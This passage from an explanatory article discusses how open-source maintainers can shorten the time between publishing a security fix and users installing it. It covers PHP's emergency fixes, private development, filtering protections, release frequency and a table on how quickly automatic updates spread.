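Decoy servers could record how soon competent break-in attempts begin after each fix comes out. If these attempts begin much sooner than before but successful break-ins don't increase, defenders are probably keeping up. If competent attempts are still rare, attackers probably haven't caught up. To tell these cases apart, investigators would also need to record which tools the attackers used, and operators would need to report how long they took to install each fix.

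The PHP case fits the first reading, since attackers made millions of attempts but few are known to have succeeded. It also had two months of preparation, help from some of the largest companies on the internet and front-page news coverage, which most flaws don't get.

### What maintainers can do

Madhavapeddy's proposals for open-source projects include private development, continuous releases and temporary protections, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog. Automatic updates can also protect users.

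Private development means writing and testing the fix where outsiders can't see it, then publishing the code and finished packages together. This would have prevented the cohttp problem, in which the fix was public before users could install it. It worked for PHP for more than two months. But it gives up public testing and review, and protects users only until the release. Lbath and colleagues say that getting fixes to users before the code becomes public is an unsolved problem. It is especially hard for open-source software, because many distributors build their own packages from the code.

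Temporary protections can block an attack before the fix is ready. For example, a network company can filter out requests that look like the attack before they reach a website's server. This can protect many sites at once without any work by their owners, as Cloudflare and others prepared to do for PHP. But the filter may also block legitimate requests or miss a variation of the attack. It doesn't protect sites outside the company's network, and anyone who sees its rules may learn what the flaw is. Maintainers should therefore still release the fix as soon as it is ready.

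Releasing more often shortens the time that a finished fix sits in public code. Frequent releases require automated tests that developers trust and people free to prepare a release at short notice. PHP Architect reports that Daniel Scherzer, one of the PHP Foundation's security staff, published the October changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages that many people install. A project that depends on so few people can't release quickly every week. Nobody has measured how much frequent releases reduce attacks.

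The evidence for automatic updates is better. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent updates repaired half the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41 days. If the remaining machines keep updating at the same rate, the share still vulnerable after t days is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the number of days needed to repair half the machines.

| Days after the fix | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, manual updates |
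|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

Real updates don't follow a perfectly steady rate, and some modern software updates much faster. But at these rates, automatic updates help little in the first few days, when a model could already have turned the fix into an exploit. They help much more after a month or longer, so they work best alongside protections that are in place on the first day.

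Automatic updates can also break software, which is why many operators turn them off. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of the automated security updates offered for code they relied on, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. For most websites, a broken update is a smaller risk than staying vulnerable for weeks. A hospital or a factory may reasonably want to test each update first, but it then needs another way to protect the system in the meantime.

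No update setting protects a server running a PHP version that no longer receives fixes. The October flaws affect versions as far back as PHP 5.4, but OffSeq lists new releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and separate code patches for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Arghire says many servers run outdated versions. Their owners have to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting parts of the site, and until then they depend mainly on filters that someone else maintains.
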